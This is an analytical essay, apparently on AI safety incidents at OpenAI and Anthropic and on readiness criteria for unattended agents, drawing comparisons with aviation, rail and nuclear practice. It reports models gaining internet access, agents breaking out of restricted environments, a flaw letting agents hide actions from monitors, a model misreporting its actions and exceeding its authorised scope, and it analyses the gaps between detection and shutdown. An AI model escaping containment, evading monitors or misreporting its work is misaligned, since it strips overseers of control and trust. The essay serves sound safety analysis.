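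OpenAI's severity ratings are debatable too. One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out. Reviewers might have rated it higher under Waymo's criterion for known bugs, which is based on the worst harm that could plausibly follow.

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that limited access under monitoring reveals what the tests miss. This is the usual argument for a limited first release, and OpenAI did find these failures before giving the model to customers. But it doesn't report how many sessions ran in the several weeks after access resumed. If there were 3,000, the absence of any serious circumvention would put its rate below about one in 1,000 sessions with 95 per cent confidence, but if there were only 100, the rate could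 be as high as one in 33.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring during the pause. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Smaller runs limit the harm if something goes wrong, but a larger run may produce abilities that did not appear in them.

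The safeguards failed again on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades made after July were insufficient. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic stop that staff were relying on did not happen.

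During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected those environments to the outside. The test resembles the ship trials in which the crew deliberately stops a generator. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October without live internet access, a narrower operating domain than before. It intends to keep the restriction until it considers its safeguards adequate, but none of these accounts gives a measure of adequacy. Exame notes that OpenAI itself judged it safe to restart.

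METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that their pilot review of part of the system earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

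In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping AI workloads in its research infrastructure. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that it stops a model within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take about 900 actions in two and a half hours but only three or four in 35 seconds. It could still take 90 in the 15 minutes before a monitor notices, so faster detection would now help more than a faster stop. If Control Room fails, it blocks all the models it controls until it recovers. That default suits research better than traffic, where a stopped vehicle can block a fire engine.

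### When the test is the dangerous stage

Nuclear engineers do as much testing as they can before loading fuel into the reactor. AI developers have no equivalent safe period, because a model can have dangerous abilities before anyone has measured them. The Hugging Face incident and Anthropic's four incidents all happened during tests where developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

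*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic spent the spring strengthening its security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set strict exit criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its normal work. Most teams had met them by early summer, but the criteria could not protect against hazards they didn't cover, and Anthropic concedes that the effort overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outside partners.

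After the incidents, Anthropic resumed its work in stages. By 31 August, its internal cybersecurity evaluations were running again, with stronger isolation and a program that blocks escape attempts. Outside evaluations had resumed under new rules. Most reinforcement learning had also restarted, after a pause of several weeks in the riskier training environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring). Some of these environments stayed closed until a person had reviewed them, and others were on hold pending an improved version of the blocking program.

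This is close to a punchlist on which some items must be resolved before handover. The condition for each group is clear, but Anthropic sets it and decides when it has been met. An earlier episode shows how such reviews can fail. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10 per cent of them, and required each repaired one to pass a new review. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automatic monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use too long.

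Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that its models might behave this badly. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the first three incidents involved six runs, which the company found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. At that rate, a test of 1,000 ordinary runs would have had a 96 per cent chance of finding no such behaviour. But when Anthropic simulated the conditions of one incident, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time.

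These figures fit a systematic fault that is rare overall but common under certain conditions. One trigger appears to have been an exercise that could not be solved within its permitted limits, combined with mixed signs about whether the surroundings were real. Anthropic had never tested that combination. Two newer models took the harmful action about 30 per cent of the time in the simulation. Anthropic doesn't know how well this predicts real behaviour, because the models took the action only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

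Anthropic was also slow to notice the incidents. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to the company that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic later found one from January that it had missed until August. A clean record is weak evidence that an agent is ready for unattended work if failures can go undetected for seven months.

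### A model that failed its review

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models in the training pause. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model had regressed from its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two areas. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went beyond its authorised scope, for instance by continuing without asking permission.

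Reviewers can judge a model against its predecessor even when they can't agree on an absolute limit. But that standard is only as good as the predecessor, and a long series of updates could pass even if each is slightly worse than the last. Dishonesty about actions is particularly serious in an unattended agent because users often depend on the agent's own report to find out what happened.

OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base. Retraining can cause regressions, so the next version will need the full set of tests again.

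### Safety cases before training

OpenAI has also proposed a hold point much earlier than release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). OpenAI would like this documentation to become a full safety case eventually, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that AI developers can match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

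*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines include practical measures such as tamper-proof records of what agents did, checks on whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and alerts that automatically pause a run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

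OpenAI soon adopted part of its own proposal. The Insider reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release.

A safety case is easier to write for a model's training than for its later use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a safety case applies only to a given context, and during training the developer controls much of that context, including the tasks and the network connections. Once employees start using the model, they can give it access to the wider internet, company messages and code, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes. The safety case then depends much more on how the model behaves.

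### Time horizons are not pass marks

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR also publishes a shorter horizon for 80 per cent success. Neither is a readiness criterion, because neither measures how long a user can safely leave an agent alone. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of eight hours might finish a task of that length in 20 minutes, and it would fail half the time.

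The measure also doesn't separate harmless failures from harmful ones. Suppose two agents each complete half of 1,000 eight-hour tasks. The first leaves the other 500 unfinished and does no harm. The second enters another company's server during ten of the tasks, five of which it completes. Both have a time horizon of eight hours, but only the first is a reasonable candidate for unattended work. To measure how often an agent does harm, evaluators would have to count harmful actions separately, over thousands of tasks that resemble the agent's future work.

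Time horizons are still useful for planning, though they don't show whether developers have the safeguards they need. A longer horizon suggests that people will soon give agents longer jobs, in which more can go wrong, so the safeguards need to be stronger.

### Can anyone set limits for a general-purpose system?

These programmes lack the fixed operating domain, published criteria set in advance, and independent approval expected for railways or nuclear plants. AI developers can reply that a general-purpose system has no fixed set of tasks. Customers want it because it can do tasks that nobody listed, so a developer that approved each task separately would not be selling what they want.

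That is a good objection to listing tasks, but a developer can also define an operating domain by what the agent may access. A company could let an agent read its accounts and draft entries, but not make payments or run for more than four hours. Similarly, Anthropic now asks its evaluation partners to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to have a monitor end the exercise if the agent goes beyond them. Software outside the model can enforce many of these limits, much as a separate device can cap a shuttle's speed. Unlike a shuttle, an agent may search for flaws in its limits, so they need repeated testing against the strongest models available.

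The objection is weaker still against criteria set in advance. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's drone trials use a short list of disqualifying events, and nobody has to predict every way a drone might cause one. A laboratory could require 3,000 monitored sessions without unauthorised access to an outside system, and 300 drills in which the automatic stop works every time. It could publish both figures before the trial, along with a rule for what happens after a failure.

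Independent approval would need a larger change. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research, another of the four, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect such behavior.

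These are serious investigations, but according to the published descriptions, the assessors can only report their findings and cannot refuse permission. thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their access also falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can judge.

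Commercial pressure is a reason to give an outside body more power. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident. If all companies had to stop at the same hold point, a cautious company would not fall behind a less cautious one by pausing.

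InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies show their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability. At the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. It would set the levels partly by how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such scores are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores, so an approving body would need enough access to measure the models itself.
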